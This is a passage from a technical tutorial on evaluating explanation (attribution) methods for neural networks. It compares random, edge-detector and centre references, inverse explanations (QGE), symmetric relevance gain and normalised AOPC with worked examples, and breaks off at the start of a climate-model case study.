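This matters when someone averages skills over several properties, because the average skill of random maps is no longer zero. Suppose we include a random number generator in the comparison as a method. If it returns a new map every time, its expected skill is 0 on robustness, faithfulness, complexity and localisation, and 1 on randomisation. If it always returns the same map, it gets 1 on robustness and 0 on the rest. Its average over the five properties is 0.2 in both cases, so a real method with an average skill of 0.2 may be no better than noise. The earlier check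 that random maps get zero skill works only if those maps follow the same redrawing rule as the reference.

### Expected scores of the random reference

For most of the ten metrics, we can work out the reference score in advance, which helps catch errors in code. The last column uses the climate maps of Bommer and colleagues, which have 13,680 grid cells.

| Metric | Expected reference score | Climate maps |
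|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 0 | 0 |
| Model Parameter Randomisation Test, Random Logit | 1 | 1 |
| Sparseness (Gini) | 1/3 | 0.33 |
| Complexity (entropy) | ln d − 0.19 | 9.33 |
| Top-K, Relevance Rank Accuracy | Region's share of the input | About 0.04 |
| Local Lipschitz Estimate | About 0.41 / size of the input noise | About 4.1 |
| Average Sensitivity | About 0.41 for standardised inputs | About 0.41 |
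| ROAD | No closed form | Depends on the model |

The Faithfulness Correlation of random maps averages zero by symmetry. If we replace every value u in a random map with 1 − u, we get another map that is equally likely. Bommer and colleagues mask 40 features at a time, so a subset whose values added up to s now adds up to 40 − s. This reverses the sign of the correlation, so positive and negative correlations of the same size are equally likely. The correlation still varies between random maps, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 for the 50 subsets that Bommer and colleagues use.

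The Gini index equals the average absolute difference between two values, divided by twice their mean. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average and have a mean of 1/2, so the index is (1/3) / (2 × 1/2) = 1/3.

For entropy, the d values add up to about d/2, so a feature with value u has a share of about 2u/d. Putting these shares into the entropy formula gives

−Σ (2u/d) ln(2u/d) = ln d − average of 2u ln(2u) = ln d − (ln 2 − 1/2) ≈ ln d − 0.19

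The results for Gini and entropy assume many features. With four features, the average Gini is 0.271 (instead of 0.333) and the average entropy is 1.214 (instead of 1.193), as in the earlier table.

In localisation tests, the chance that a feature near the top of a random ranking falls inside the marked region equals the region's share of the input. Bommer and colleagues mark a box in the North Atlantic that covers roughly 600 of the 13,680 cells, or about 4%.

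The robustness metrics use the distance between two explanation maps. For two random maps with d cells, this distance is about √(d/6), because the squared difference between two independent uniform values averages 1/6. The Local Lipschitz Estimate divides this distance by the change in the input, which is about 0.1√d for noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each cell. The result is √(1/6)/0.1 ≈ 4.1. Average Sensitivity divides the distance by the size of the input, which is about √d for standardised data.

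Under these two formulas, users can raise every robustness skill by adding less noise. Halving the noise halves the change in a smooth explanation map, but the redrawn random map still changes completely. A method's skill would then rise from 0.90 to 0.95 on both metrics. Robustness skills from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same amount of noise.

Bommer and colleagues found lower skills on Complexity than on Sparseness and attributed the high entropy of their maps to noisy climate data. The logarithm in the entropy formula must account for part of the gap, since even a highly concentrated map gets a low Complexity skill. For example, a map of 13,680 cells that spreads its importance evenly over a tenth of them has a Gini index of 0.90, which gives a Sparseness skill of 0.85, but its entropy is ln 1,368 = 7.22, which gives a Complexity skill of only 1 −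 7.22/9.33 = 0.23.

The reference scores for Gini and entropy also depend on the distribution of the random values. If we use the absolute values of normally distributed noise, the expected Gini index is 0.41 instead of 0.33. A map with an index of 0.40 then has a skill of −0.02 instead of 0.10. Metrics that use only the order of the features aren't affected, because independent draws from any continuous distribution put the features in a random order.

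### An edge detector that beats real methods

*IROF* (Rieger and Hansen, 2020) shows how much a conclusion can depend on the choice between a random and a model-blind reference. Its metric, Iterative Removal of Features, is a form of pixel flipping that removes whole segments of an image. An algorithm divides the image into segments of similar pixels. The metric ranks the segments by their average importance, replaces them one by one with the dataset's mean colour, and records the model's output as a fraction of its original value. The score is the area over the resulting curve, so higher is better.

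They applied the metric to a network that classifies photographs of skin lesions into seven diseases. Their random reference removed segments in random order, and their model-blind reference was a Sobel filter. In the table, a skill score of 100 is perfect. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, and Grad-CAM produces a coarse map from the activations and gradients of a late layer.

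| Explanation | Raw score | Skill against random | Skill against Sobel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.2 | 0.00 | −0.16 |
| LIME | 23.2 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| Saliency | 25.7 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Integrated Gradients | 29.2 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Sobel | 30.3 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 33.0 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Grad-CAM | 35.2 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| SmoothGrad | 35.3 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

All six methods have some skill when scored against the random reference, but three have none when scored against Sobel. Saliency is the most worrying case because, as Rieger and Hansen point out, researchers often use it to check neural networks for medical tasks. In this comparison, it identified the important segments less well than Sobel, a filter that uses no information from the network.

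Changing the reference doesn't change the order of the methods on a single metric, since all of them are measured from the same new zero. It can change their order in an average over several metrics, because each metric's weight in the average depends on the distance between its reference and the perfect score.

The result may not hold for other networks. Rieger and Hansen warn that they only fine-tuned their network on a small dataset. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they tested five network architectures with a hundred images. All the explanation methods beat the random reference on every architecture, and all except LIME also beat Sobel.

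A negative skill against Sobel also doesn't prove that a map is unrelated to the model. A skin lesion may be the only thing in the photograph with clear outlines, and if the network relies on the lesion, an edge detector will find the right segments by luck. The safer conclusion is that Saliency's score on this task is no evidence that the method is more useful than an edge detector.

Guided backpropagation outperforms both references, although its maps are known to change little when the network's weights are randomised. Using an untrained model as a reference would be the natural way to test whether its lead over Sobel depends at all on what the network learned.

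### Pointing at the middle of the image

In localisation tests on photographs, the middle of the image is often a better reference than a random point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, evaluated explanations with the Pointing Game, which measures how often the highest point of a map lies on the object in question. A random point's chance of landing on the object equals the share of the image the object covers, but the centre lies on the object much more often than that.

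*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) notes that pointing at the centre does well in this game. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found the accuracy of centre pointing "surprisingly high" and switched to a harder version of the test that uses more of the map than its highest point. Research on where people look in videos has the same problem. *Compressed-domain visual saliency models* (2016) uses a small Gaussian bump at the centre of the frame as a reference and attributes its strong performance to the habit of keeping important objects near the middle when filming.

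Suppose the object covers 25% of the average image and includes the central point in 60% of images. A method that hits the object 70% of the time then has a skill score of (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60 against a random point and (0.70 − 0.60) / 0.40 = 0.25 against the central point.

*Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions* (2016) reports a method that beat the random reference in every category of object but was only slightly more accurate on average than the centre reference. The gains over the centre reference were large for some categories, such as animals, possibly because animals, unlike people, don't tend to be in the middle of a photograph. A single average skill score would hide this variation between categories.

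*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) also separates the harder images, where the object covers less than a quarter of the picture and at least one other kind of object is present. Its method beat the centre reference on the Pointing Game overall, but beat Grad-CAM only on these harder images.

Another solution is to change the images so that the centre has no advantage. Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 randomly placed geometric objects, and asked a model questions about them. Two questions about the same scene can have different target objects, so an edge detector or a central bump can't be right for both.

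No reference can correct a localisation metric when the model doesn't use the marked region. Wang and Wang trained a linear model to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights so that the top-left corner pixel contributed most to every class. The change raised the scores of all classes equally, so the model's accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The pixel with the largest exact contribution was on the digit in 100% of the images before the change and in none afterwards. A correct explanation of the changed model would have a large negative skill score with the centre as the reference.

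### Three dummy methods on 14 metrics

Stassin and colleagues tested the metrics by ranking three dummy methods, which produce uninformative maps, alongside nine real ones. The dummy methods were a Sobel filter, a central Gaussian, and a random map redrawn for every explanation. The comparison covered 14 metrics and 2,000 images each from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, with two network architectures on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10.

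| Property | Sobel | Central Gaussian | Random, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Depends on the image | Bad | No clear expectation |
| Randomisation | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Robustness | Bad on two metrics, among the best on one | Best on at least two metrics | Bad on at least two metrics |
| Faithfulness | Inconsistent | Inconsistent | Inconsistent |

The random map ranks well in the randomisation tests, a problem that Bommer and colleagues avoid by keeping their map fixed. Stassin and colleagues add that a real method with a random component could get an undeservedly good rank in the same way. The Gaussian, by contrast, does well on robustness because it is the same for every input.

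The robustness metrics give Sobel conflicting ranks. It ranks badly on Average Sensitivity and on Max-Sensitivity, which takes the largest change instead of the mean, but among the best methods on the Local Lipschitz Estimate. Stassin and colleagues expected a bad rank because small changes in an image create new edges, and they see this as a reason to prefer the two sensitivity metrics.

The faithfulness metrics gave the most troubling results. None of the dummy methods is designed to find the features the model relies on, so all three should rank near the bottom. But none of the six metrics ranked all three badly across the models and datasets. Monotonicity Arya ranked the Gaussian first on one dataset and last on the other. Pixel flipping and Selectivity, which removes square patches instead of single pixels, ranked the random map well on ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier.

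These are average ranks, so they don't show how far the random map was ahead of or behind the real methods, but they do indicate that the metric can cause a negative skill score against a random reference.

### How random masking flatters the random reference

Pixel flipping can favour a random map because removing scattered pixels creates an image unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's output may then drop even if the removed pixels contained little useful information.

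Wang and Wang found that masking pixels in random order initially lowered VGG-16's output on ImageNet photographs faster than masking them in the order given by Grad-CAM. The difference shrank as they masked more pixels. Three methods with scattered maps (the gradient, guided backpropagation and DeConvNet) always did better than three methods whose important pixels lie next to each other, including Grad-CAM.

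To separate the effect of where the pixels were from the effect of how scattered they were, they took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of about 50,000, and masked those in random order. This lowered the output faster than either Grad-CAM's order or a random order over the whole image. Grad-CAM had therefore found a relevant part of the image, but its order scored worse because it masked that part in solid blocks. The advantage of the scattered order disappeared as the masked pixels filled in the area.

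The random reference therefore scores too high, which lowers the skill scores of smooth maps most. Suppose Grad-CAM has an AOPC of 0.40 and the best possible order has 0.80. If removing random pixels gives 0.45, Grad-CAM's skill is −0.14. If removing random patches about as large as Grad-CAM's blocks gives 0.25, its skill is 0.27. The second score is fairer because both orders damage the image in a similar way.

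Using patches may not be enough. Selectivity also removes patches, yet Stassin and colleagues found that the random map still ranked well when they masked with black. Rieger and Hansen removed segments that follow the natural boundaries in the image and filled them with the mean colour. Their random reference came last on every ImageNet network and on the skin lesions. Their significance tests also separated Saliency from random removal more clearly with the mean colour than with black. The two studies used different models and images, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the shape and colour of the masks matter as well as their size.

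Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) found the same problem more recently in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*. They tested three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, removing between 10% and 50% of the pixels by deleting them, blurring them or replacing them with the mean of each colour channel. Deletion often failed to separate random pixels from real explanations on all four models, and mean replacement failed on all three convolutional networks. SmoothGrad also ranked first under these metrics on the convolutional networks, and Cohen and colleagues suspect this is because its maps are scattered across the image.

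Their alternative uses an image generator, Stable Diffusion, to repaint the most important patches as the model's second most likely class. An explanation scores only if the model then predicts that class, so an arbitrary change of prediction caused by a damaged image no longer counts. This metric clearly separated real methods from the random reference and ranked Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method, first on the convolutional networks.

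However, Cohen and colleagues repaint patches of 16 by 16 pixels because the generator has difficulty with isolated pixels, so some of the improvement may come from using patches rather than from repainting. The metric also works only for classes that the generator can draw.

A better masking value could reduce the damage, but among the usual ones, those that remove more information also produce less natural images. Picard and colleagues measured how much each value lowered the model's outputs and how far the resulting images were from real ones in the model's internal representation. None of the values tested did well on both measures. Many didn't remove all the information, since the model still confidently predicted a class when the masking value filled the whole image. Picard and colleagues propose generating a masking image for each model that activates as few features as possible in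 its second-to-last layer, which improves the trade-off.

Researchers who use a standard masking value can at least repeat the test with another. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces an explanation method for the image model VMamba, runs the test once with pixels replaced by the mean colour and once with pixels replaced by a blurred version of the image. Its method beats Integrated Gradients in both cases. To compute a skill score, researchers have to rerun the random reference with each masking value, because the damage from random masking also depends on that value.

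## Finding the best and worst scores an explanation could get

The score of a random reference depends on chance. Pixel flipping uses only the order of the features, so N features allow N! different explanations (1 × 2 × … × N), and a random reference is one of them. The four-place model allows only 24, few enough to score them all.

The 24 orders have AOPC scores from 3.0 to 7.0, with an average of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.18. The gradient map scores 4.4, which is below average. It scores higher than 8 of the orders and lower than 15, so someone who compares it with a single random order has a one in three chance of concluding that it is better than random.

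A skill score magnifies the problem because the random draw's score also appears in the denominator. If the perfect score is 7.0, the gradient map's skill is −0.30 against the average order, 0.35 against the worst order (3.0) and −12 against the second-best order (6.8).

### Averaging several random draws

Averaging the scores of K random explanations gives a steadier reference than a single draw, because the standard deviation of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of K. On the four-place model, it falls from 1.18 for one draw to 0.37 for ten and 0.12 for a hundred. The gradient map scores 0.6 below the average random explanation, so about 16 draws put it two standard deviations from the reference.

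*DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, computes AOPC with features removed most important first, least important first, and in random order. It averages the random-order score over several permutations.

The drawback is the extra computation, since each draw needs a full run of the metric. However, all methods can and should share the same draws for a given input, because subtracting the same number from every score keeps the methods in the same order. Separate draws would add different noise to each score, which could change that order.

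### The inverse explanation and the Quality Gap Estimate

Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, replace the random draw with the inverse explanation. The feature with the largest importance value gets the smallest, the feature with the second largest gets the second smallest, and so on. Their Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) is the difference between the two scores:

QGE = score of the explanation − score of its inverse

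Reversing a ranking should make its score much worse if the ranking is good, but change it little if the ranking is mediocre. The estimate takes two runs of the metric, as does a comparison with one random ranking.

In the four-place model, the contribution map (6, 3, 1, 0) has the inverse (0, 1, 3, 6). Their AOPC scores are 7.0 and 3.0, so the QGE is 4.0. The gradient map (2, 3, 1, 4) has the inverse (3, 2, 4, 1). Their scores are 4.4 and 5.6, so the QGE is −1.2.

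Both pairs of scores add up to 10, the model's original output, because the model is additive, meaning each feature's effect on the output doesn't depend on the others. After any number of removals in one order, the features still in place are the ones the reverse order removes first. The drops from the removed and remaining features add up to the full drop of 10, and so do the two averages. The QGE is therefore twice the score's difference from the random average: 2 × (7.0 − 5.0) = 4.0 and 2 × (4.4 − 5.0) = −1.2. This means one extra run of the metric gives the same information here as averaging all 24 orders.

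This breaks down when features interact. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use a small model whose features can stand in for each other:

f₃(x) = 0.7 × (x₁ or x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ or x₄)

Each bracket is 1 if at least one of its features is present, so the output only drops once both are gone. The table shows four of the possible orders, starting with all features present. (Edin and colleagues leave out step 0 and divide by the number of removals, as the rest of this section does for their models.)

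| Removal order | AOPC | AOPC of the reverse | QGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.20 |
| 3, 1, 2, 4 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.00 |
| 3, 4, 1, 2 | 0.400 | 0.600 | −0.20 |
| 1, 3, 4, 2 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.00 |

The average AOPC over all orders is 0.417. The last order has the lowest possible AOPC, but its QGE is zero because its reverse has the same AOPC. The third order has the lowest possible QGE, although its AOPC is only slightly below average.

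Eiras-Franco and colleagues observe that QGE values centre on zero, so if QGE also ranks explanations correctly, its sign separates above-average explanations from below-average ones. The values centre on zero for any model, because reversing an order flips the sign of its QGE without changing the size. The sign's reliability therefore depends on how often QGE ranks explanations correctly.

### How often QGE keeps the right order

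Eiras-Franco and colleagues scored every possible feature order for five inputs from each of two small tabular datasets, Avila with 10 features (3,628,800 orders) and Glass with 9 (362,880). They compared the ranking by QGE with the ranking by the raw pixel-flipping score using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order.

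QGE reached a tau of 0.70 on Avila and 0.74 on Glass. A tau of 0.70 means it put 85% of pairs in the right order. It took more than six draws of random references to match these figures. When measured by Spearman's rank correlation, QGE beat averages of up to four draws on Avila and five on Glass. Its lead was largest among high-quality explanations, which people usually want to compare.

The result depends on giving every explanation its own random draws. If all the explanations of an input shared one draw, subtracting it would leave their order unchanged and tau would be exactly 1. The paper doesn't say which it did, but its results imply separate draws. On the same inputs, QGE's lead over one draw was 0.198 on Avila and 0.241 on Glass, so one draw had a tau of 0.50 on both.

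Suppose we subtract a separate random score from each of two random explanations' scores. Half the time, the gap between the explanations' own scores is larger than the gap between the subtracted scores, so their order stays the same. The other half of the time, the subtracted gap is larger, and the order stays the same only if the higher-scoring explanation had the smaller score subtracted, which happens in half of these cases. Separate draws therefore keep 1/2 + 1/4 = 75% of pairs in the right order and reverse 25%, which gives a tau of 0.50.

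A researcher who ranks several methods on the same input can therefore do better than QGE by using the same random draws for every method. With nine methods, QGE takes 18 runs of the metric. The same number of runs is enough to score all nine methods and nine shared random draws, which preserve the methods' order perfectly. The shared draws still leave some error in the position of zero, so QGE is more attractive for judging a single explanation, provided that the features don't interact much.

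For larger inputs, Eiras-Franco and colleagues sampled explanations at random instead of listing them all. The table shows how much higher QGE's tau was than that of one separate random draw.

| Metric | Data | Gain in tau |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | MNIST digits | 0.21 |
| Pixel flipping | ImageNet, blocks of 32 by 32 pixels | 0.11 to 0.15 |
| Pixel flipping | News texts | 0.09 |
| Pixel flipping | CIFAR images, blocks of 4 by 4 pixels | 0.05 |
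| Pixel flipping | ImageNet, single pixels | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| Faithfulness Correlation | ImageNet | 0.01 |
| Relevance Mass Accuracy | Coloured digits | 0.50 |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy | Coloured digits | 0.09 |
| Top-K | Coloured digits | 0.02 |

A separate random draw has a tau of about 0.50, so a gain of 0.50 means that QGE preserved the order almost perfectly. This happened with Relevance Mass Accuracy, the share of total importance that falls inside the marked region. Reversing a random map turns a large share inside the region into a correspondingly small one, so the inverse carries the same information as the original.

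A gain near zero means the inverse was about as useful as an unrelated random map. For Top-K, this happens because the inverse's top k features are the original's bottom k, which give little information about the original's top k.

On single pixels, QGE ordered only about 76% to 77% of pairs correctly, compared with 75% for a random draw. Eiras-Franco and colleagues think QGE helps more with blocks because block-level explanations are better.

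They attribute the result for Faithfulness Correlation to the metric's instability. Scoring the map and its inverse on the same random subsets of features should remove much of this noise.

A large gain in tau also doesn't guarantee that the differences between the explanations matter. One of the largest gains on pixel flipping, 0.43, came from an untrained network on the Avila data. The raw scores of its explanations had a standard deviation of only 0.001, so QGE was correctly ranking explanations that were almost equally good.

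In a separate test of reliability, which scores from 0 to 1 how consistently a metric behaves when the inputs or the model change, Eiras-Franco and colleagues again compared QGE with one random draw:

| Metric | Fashion-MNIST: one draw | Fashion-MNIST: QGE | ImageNet: one draw | ImageNet: QGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.579 | 0.801 | 0.634 | 0.849 |
| Relevance Rank Accuracy | 0.599 | 0.598 | 0.594 | 0.568 |
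| Relevance Mass Accuracy | 0.585 | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.619 |

Pixel flipping became much more reliable, but the localisation metrics barely changed, and Relevance Rank Accuracy got slightly worse on both datasets. Part of the gain on pixel flipping may come from no longer adding the noise of a random draw. We can't check this from the table because it doesn't include the raw metric with nothing subtracted.

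### Where the inverse helps and where it fails

The inverse has an advantage over random pixels that these comparisons don't show. The inverse of a smooth map such as Grad-CAM's is also smooth, so the map and its inverse both remove the image in blocks, and neither gains from scattering the removed pixels.

Like a random permutation, the inverse is useless for Complexity and Sparseness, where every method gets a QGE of zero. As a quick alternative, Eiras-Franco and colleagues suggest reversing the ranking by changing the sign of every value. For the robustness metrics, this leaves the distance between two maps the same, so every method again gets zero.

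The inverse also makes a poor reference in the skill formula. Each method would have its own reference score, and the inverse of a bad explanation scores well, which brings the denominator close to zero. On the four-place model, the gradient map would get (4.4 − 5.6) / (7.0 − 5.6) = −0.86. Dividing the QGE by the distance between the best and worst possible scores works better, giving 4.0 / 4.0 = 1.00 for the contribution map and −1.2 / 4.0 = −0.30 for the gradient map. Both maps get the same skills against the average of all random orders, as they must for any additive model.

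### Symmetric relevance gain

The reversed order also helps with choosing a masking value. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, ran pixel flipping in both directions on 100 ImageNet photographs. When the least important regions are masked first, a good explanation keeps the model's output high for as long as possible.

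The experiment used 40 set-ups, which combined five ways of filling the removed regions, four numbers of regions (25 to 5,000) and two versions of ResNet-50. The fillings ranged from the mean colour to repainting by a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings of the explanation methods when the most important regions were removed first, and 23 when the least important were removed first.

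In one example, Blücher and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients, LRP and Saliency. When they filled the removed regions with content from other training images, Integrated Gradients ranked best if the most important regions were removed first and worst if the least important were removed first. When they used the diffusion model instead, it ranked worst in the first case and best in the second.

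The masking value matters partly because it determines how far a method can beat a random order. Suppose the output is a probability and r is the average area under the curve for random orders. Removing the most important regions first can lower the area by at most r, and removing the least important first can raise it by at most 1 − r. If masking quickly ruins the image, r is small and the first test has little room to separate good methods from random ones. If masking does little damage, r is large and the second test has little room to do so.

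Blücher and colleagues add the two improvements to get the symmetric relevance gain (SRG):

SRG = (r − area with most important first) + (area with least important first − r)

The random score r cancels, leaving the area between the two curves. For pixel flipping, this area is the same quantity as QGE, although the two papers use it for different purposes. Using this area as the score cut the number of rankings to 7, and the remaining disagreements involved only low-ranked methods or methods adjacent in the ranking. LRP's score also varied much less across the set-ups, with a variance of 0.0005, compared with 0.011 and 0.013 for the one-sided tests.

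Consistent rankings are useful because a researcher can no longer change which method wins by choosing a different masking value. They don't show that the ranking is right, since a metric that didn't use the model at all would also give the same ranking with every masking value. A method also gets a higher SRG for ordering the unimportant regions correctly, which some users don't care about.

In the final comparison, Shapley values came first with 0.47, followed by LRP with 0.35, Integrated Gradients with 0.23 and input times gradient with 0.05. The theoretical maximum is 1, because the two kinds of room, r and 1 − r, add up to 1. But a score close to 1 would require a single region to carry nearly the whole prediction, so that the output collapses at the first removal when the most important regions are removed first, and holds until the last removal when they are removed last. Without knowing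 how high any explanation could score on these images, we can't tell whether 0.47 is mediocre or nearly perfect.

### Two perfect explanations with different scores

Edin and colleagues show how misleading a theoretical maximum can be with two linear models:

f₁(x) = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂(x) = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

For the input (1, 1, 1, 1), both models output 1, and each feature contributes its weight. Suppose an explanation method returns exactly these weights for both models. Removing the features of f₁ from most to least important, by setting them to zero, lowers the output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after each step, which averages 0.75. For f₂ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90.

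A random order removes a quarter of the output per step on average, whatever the weights, so its expected AOPC is (0.25 + 0.50 + 0.75 + 1.00) / 4 = 0.625 on both models.

| | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| AOPC of the perfect explanation | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Average AOPC of random orders | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| AOPC of the worst order | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Skill with a perfect score of 1 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| QGE | 0.25 | 0.55 |
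| Skill with the attainable limit as perfect score | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both explanations are exactly right, yet their skills are 0.33 and 0.73. f₂ gets the higher score because it relies mostly on one feature, but a reader who saw only the skills would conclude that the method explains f₂ much better. QGE has the same fault. Subtracting the inverse's score measures how far an explanation is from its opposite, but the largest possible distance still depends on the model. Only the attainable limit gives both explanations a skill of 1.

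The theoretical range of such metrics follows directly from their definition. For instance, *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing some of a language model's attention layers affects explanations, gives the range of its comprehensiveness measure as −1 to 1. On f₁, however, an explanation can only score between 0.50 and 0.75.

The theoretical maximum is still the right choice for some questions. A user may want models whose decisions depend on only a few features, and f₂ is better in that respect. Edin and colleagues accept that this can be desirable but argue for measuring it separately, using entropy, instead of letting it affect a faithfulness score.

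Switching to the attainable limit can't change the ranking of methods on one input, but it changes that input's weight in an average. On f₁, the distance from the random average to the perfect score shrinks from 0.375 to 0.125, so every difference in skill triples. On f₂ it shrinks only to 0.275. If the best possible order is barely better than a random one, as with the untrained network on the Avila data, normalisation turns trivial differences into large ones. Researchers should report the width of the attainable range as well as the normalised score.

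### Searching for the limits

Normalised AOPC places a raw score between the lowest and highest that any feature order could get for the same model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest AOPC) / (highest AOPC − lowest AOPC)

This is a skill score with the worst order as an adversarial reference and the best order as the perfect score. (The paper's own equation subtracts the highest AOPC in the numerator, which would give the best order 0 and the worst −1. Its algorithm subtracts the lowest, as here.)

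The exact version tries all N! orders, which Edin and colleagues did for texts of up to 12 words. A 12-word text has about 479 million orders. But the drop at each step depends only on which words are missing, not on the order in which they were removed, so it is enough to run the model once on each of the 2ᴺ combinations of words. For 12 words that is 4,096 runs, and adding up the drops then gives the best and worst orders. Even this method becomes impossible at around 30 or 40 words.

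For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which keeps only a limited number of partial orders, B, at each stage:

1. Remove each feature on its own, record the drop in output, and keep the B best.
2. Extend each of these by every feature that it hasn't yet removed.
3. Add up the drops so far and again keep the B best.
4. Repeat until the orders include every feature.

One search looks for the highest total and a second looks for the lowest. Together they take about B × N² runs of the model. With B = 5 and BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, the searches took about a minute for a 100-word text on an A100 graphics processor. They took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens (words or parts of words). Researchers can reuse the limits for every explanation method they test.

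Beam search can miss the best order when features interact. In the model f₃, where x₁ and x₂ can substitute for each other, removing any single feature has no effect, so the search has no basis for choosing the first one. Suppose B is 1 and the search happens to keep x₃. Removing x₄ next lowers the output the most, by 0.3, and the search ends with the order 3, 4, 1, 2 and an AOPC of 0.40. The true maximum is 0.60. An explanation with the best order would then get a normalised score of (0.600 − 0.325) / (0.400 − 0.325) = 3.67. Any score above 1 or below 0 is therefore a sign that B is too small.

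Edin and colleagues choose B by starting at 1 and doubling it until the limits stay the same for two rounds in a row. A value of 5 was enough for four of their five long-text datasets, but models trained on AG-News, a collection of news articles, needed 1,000. Length can't explain the larger value, because the articles were shorter than many of the reviews in the other datasets. They suspect that some groups of words only affect the output when all of them are missing, as in f₃, but they haven't tested this.

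### Models change places more than methods do

Edin and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on twelve language models. The best and worst possible scores varied widely between models, even on the same texts. On short restaurant and business reviews from Yelp, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 on average for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A score of 0.25 is close to the best possible for the first model but poor for the second. They list eleven studies that compare raw AOPC scores across models, and they argue that these studies' conclusions may be wrong.

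The table shows Kendall's tau between the rankings before and after normalisation, for longer texts. Comprehensiveness here is AOPC with the most important words removed first, and sufficiency is AOPC with the least important removed first.

| Dataset | Models: comprehensiveness | Models: sufficiency | Methods: comprehensiveness | Methods: sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
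| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of the models much more than the ranking of the methods. The exception was sufficiency on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, where the order of the models didn't change. SNLI and AG-News had only three models each, so their figures can change a lot if two models swap places.

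The methods' correlations are high, but some are as low as 0.81, so Edin and colleagues overstate the result when they write that normalisation "did not alter the faithfulness ranking" of methods within a model. Normalisation changes each input's weight in the average, so the ranking across many inputs can change. Anyone comparing methods on a single model can probably skip the search, but the search could still change a close result.

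Normalisation had a larger effect on short texts. Edin and colleagues suggest that this is because long texts contain many words the model ignores, and removing these adds steps where nothing changes. For example, if we add 96 irrelevant features to each of the linear models, the perfect explanations score 0.990 and 0.996 instead of 0.75 and 0.90, which leaves little difference for normalisation to correct.

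### A random order is not always halfway

Normalised AOPC shows where an explanation stands between the worst and best possible, but not whether it beats chance. In an additive model a random order averages exactly 0.5. In other models it can be well above or below that, as f₃ and another small model from the same paper show:

f₄(x) = 0.7 × (x₁ and x₂) + 0.3 × (x₃ and x₄)

Each bracket of f₄ needs both of its features, so the output drops as soon as either is removed, and almost any removal order scores well.

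| | f₃ ("or") | f₄ ("and") |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest AOPC | 0.325 | 0.650 |
| Average AOPC of random orders | 0.417 | 0.833 |
| Highest AOPC | 0.600 | 0.925 |
| Normalised AOPC of the random average | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The order 3, 1, 2, 4 has a higher normalised AOPC on f₄ (0.64) than on f₃ (0.36), but it beats the random average only on f₃. Its skill score, with the random average as the reference and the highest AOPC as the perfect score, is therefore positive on f₃ (0.05) and negative on f₄ (−0.09).

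The same uncertainty affects the paper's results for real models. DecompX, the best explanation method on the longer Yelp reviews, got a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 on a BERT model trained on film reviews and 0.44 on the corresponding RoBERTa model. Edin and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa processes information in a way that doesn't fit the assumptions behind current explanation methods. A score of 0.44 would be worse than chance if random orders averaged 0.5 on that model, but would show some skill if they averaged 0.33. Measuring the random average would add little computation. For a text of 100 words, a beam search with B = 5 takes about 50,000 runs of the model, while ten random orders take 1,000.

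## A full comparison worked through: explanation methods on a climate network

In a peer-reviewed 2024 climate study, Bommer and colleagues apply ten metrics to ten explanation methods on two networks, then choose one method. Readers can use the study's published settings to work out which skill scores reflect the methods and which come largely from the metrics or the reference.

### Two networks that date temperature maps

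The data come from 40 runs of the climate model CESM1. All the runs have the same outside influences, such as greenhouse gases, but each starts from slightly different atmospheric conditions. Each run covers 1920 to 2080 and gives 161 maps of annual temperature, for a total of 6,440 maps, each with 144 × 95 = 13,680 grid cells. Bommer and colleagues standardised every cell by subtracting its average over the training maps and dividing by its standard deviation. They set eight runs aside for testing.

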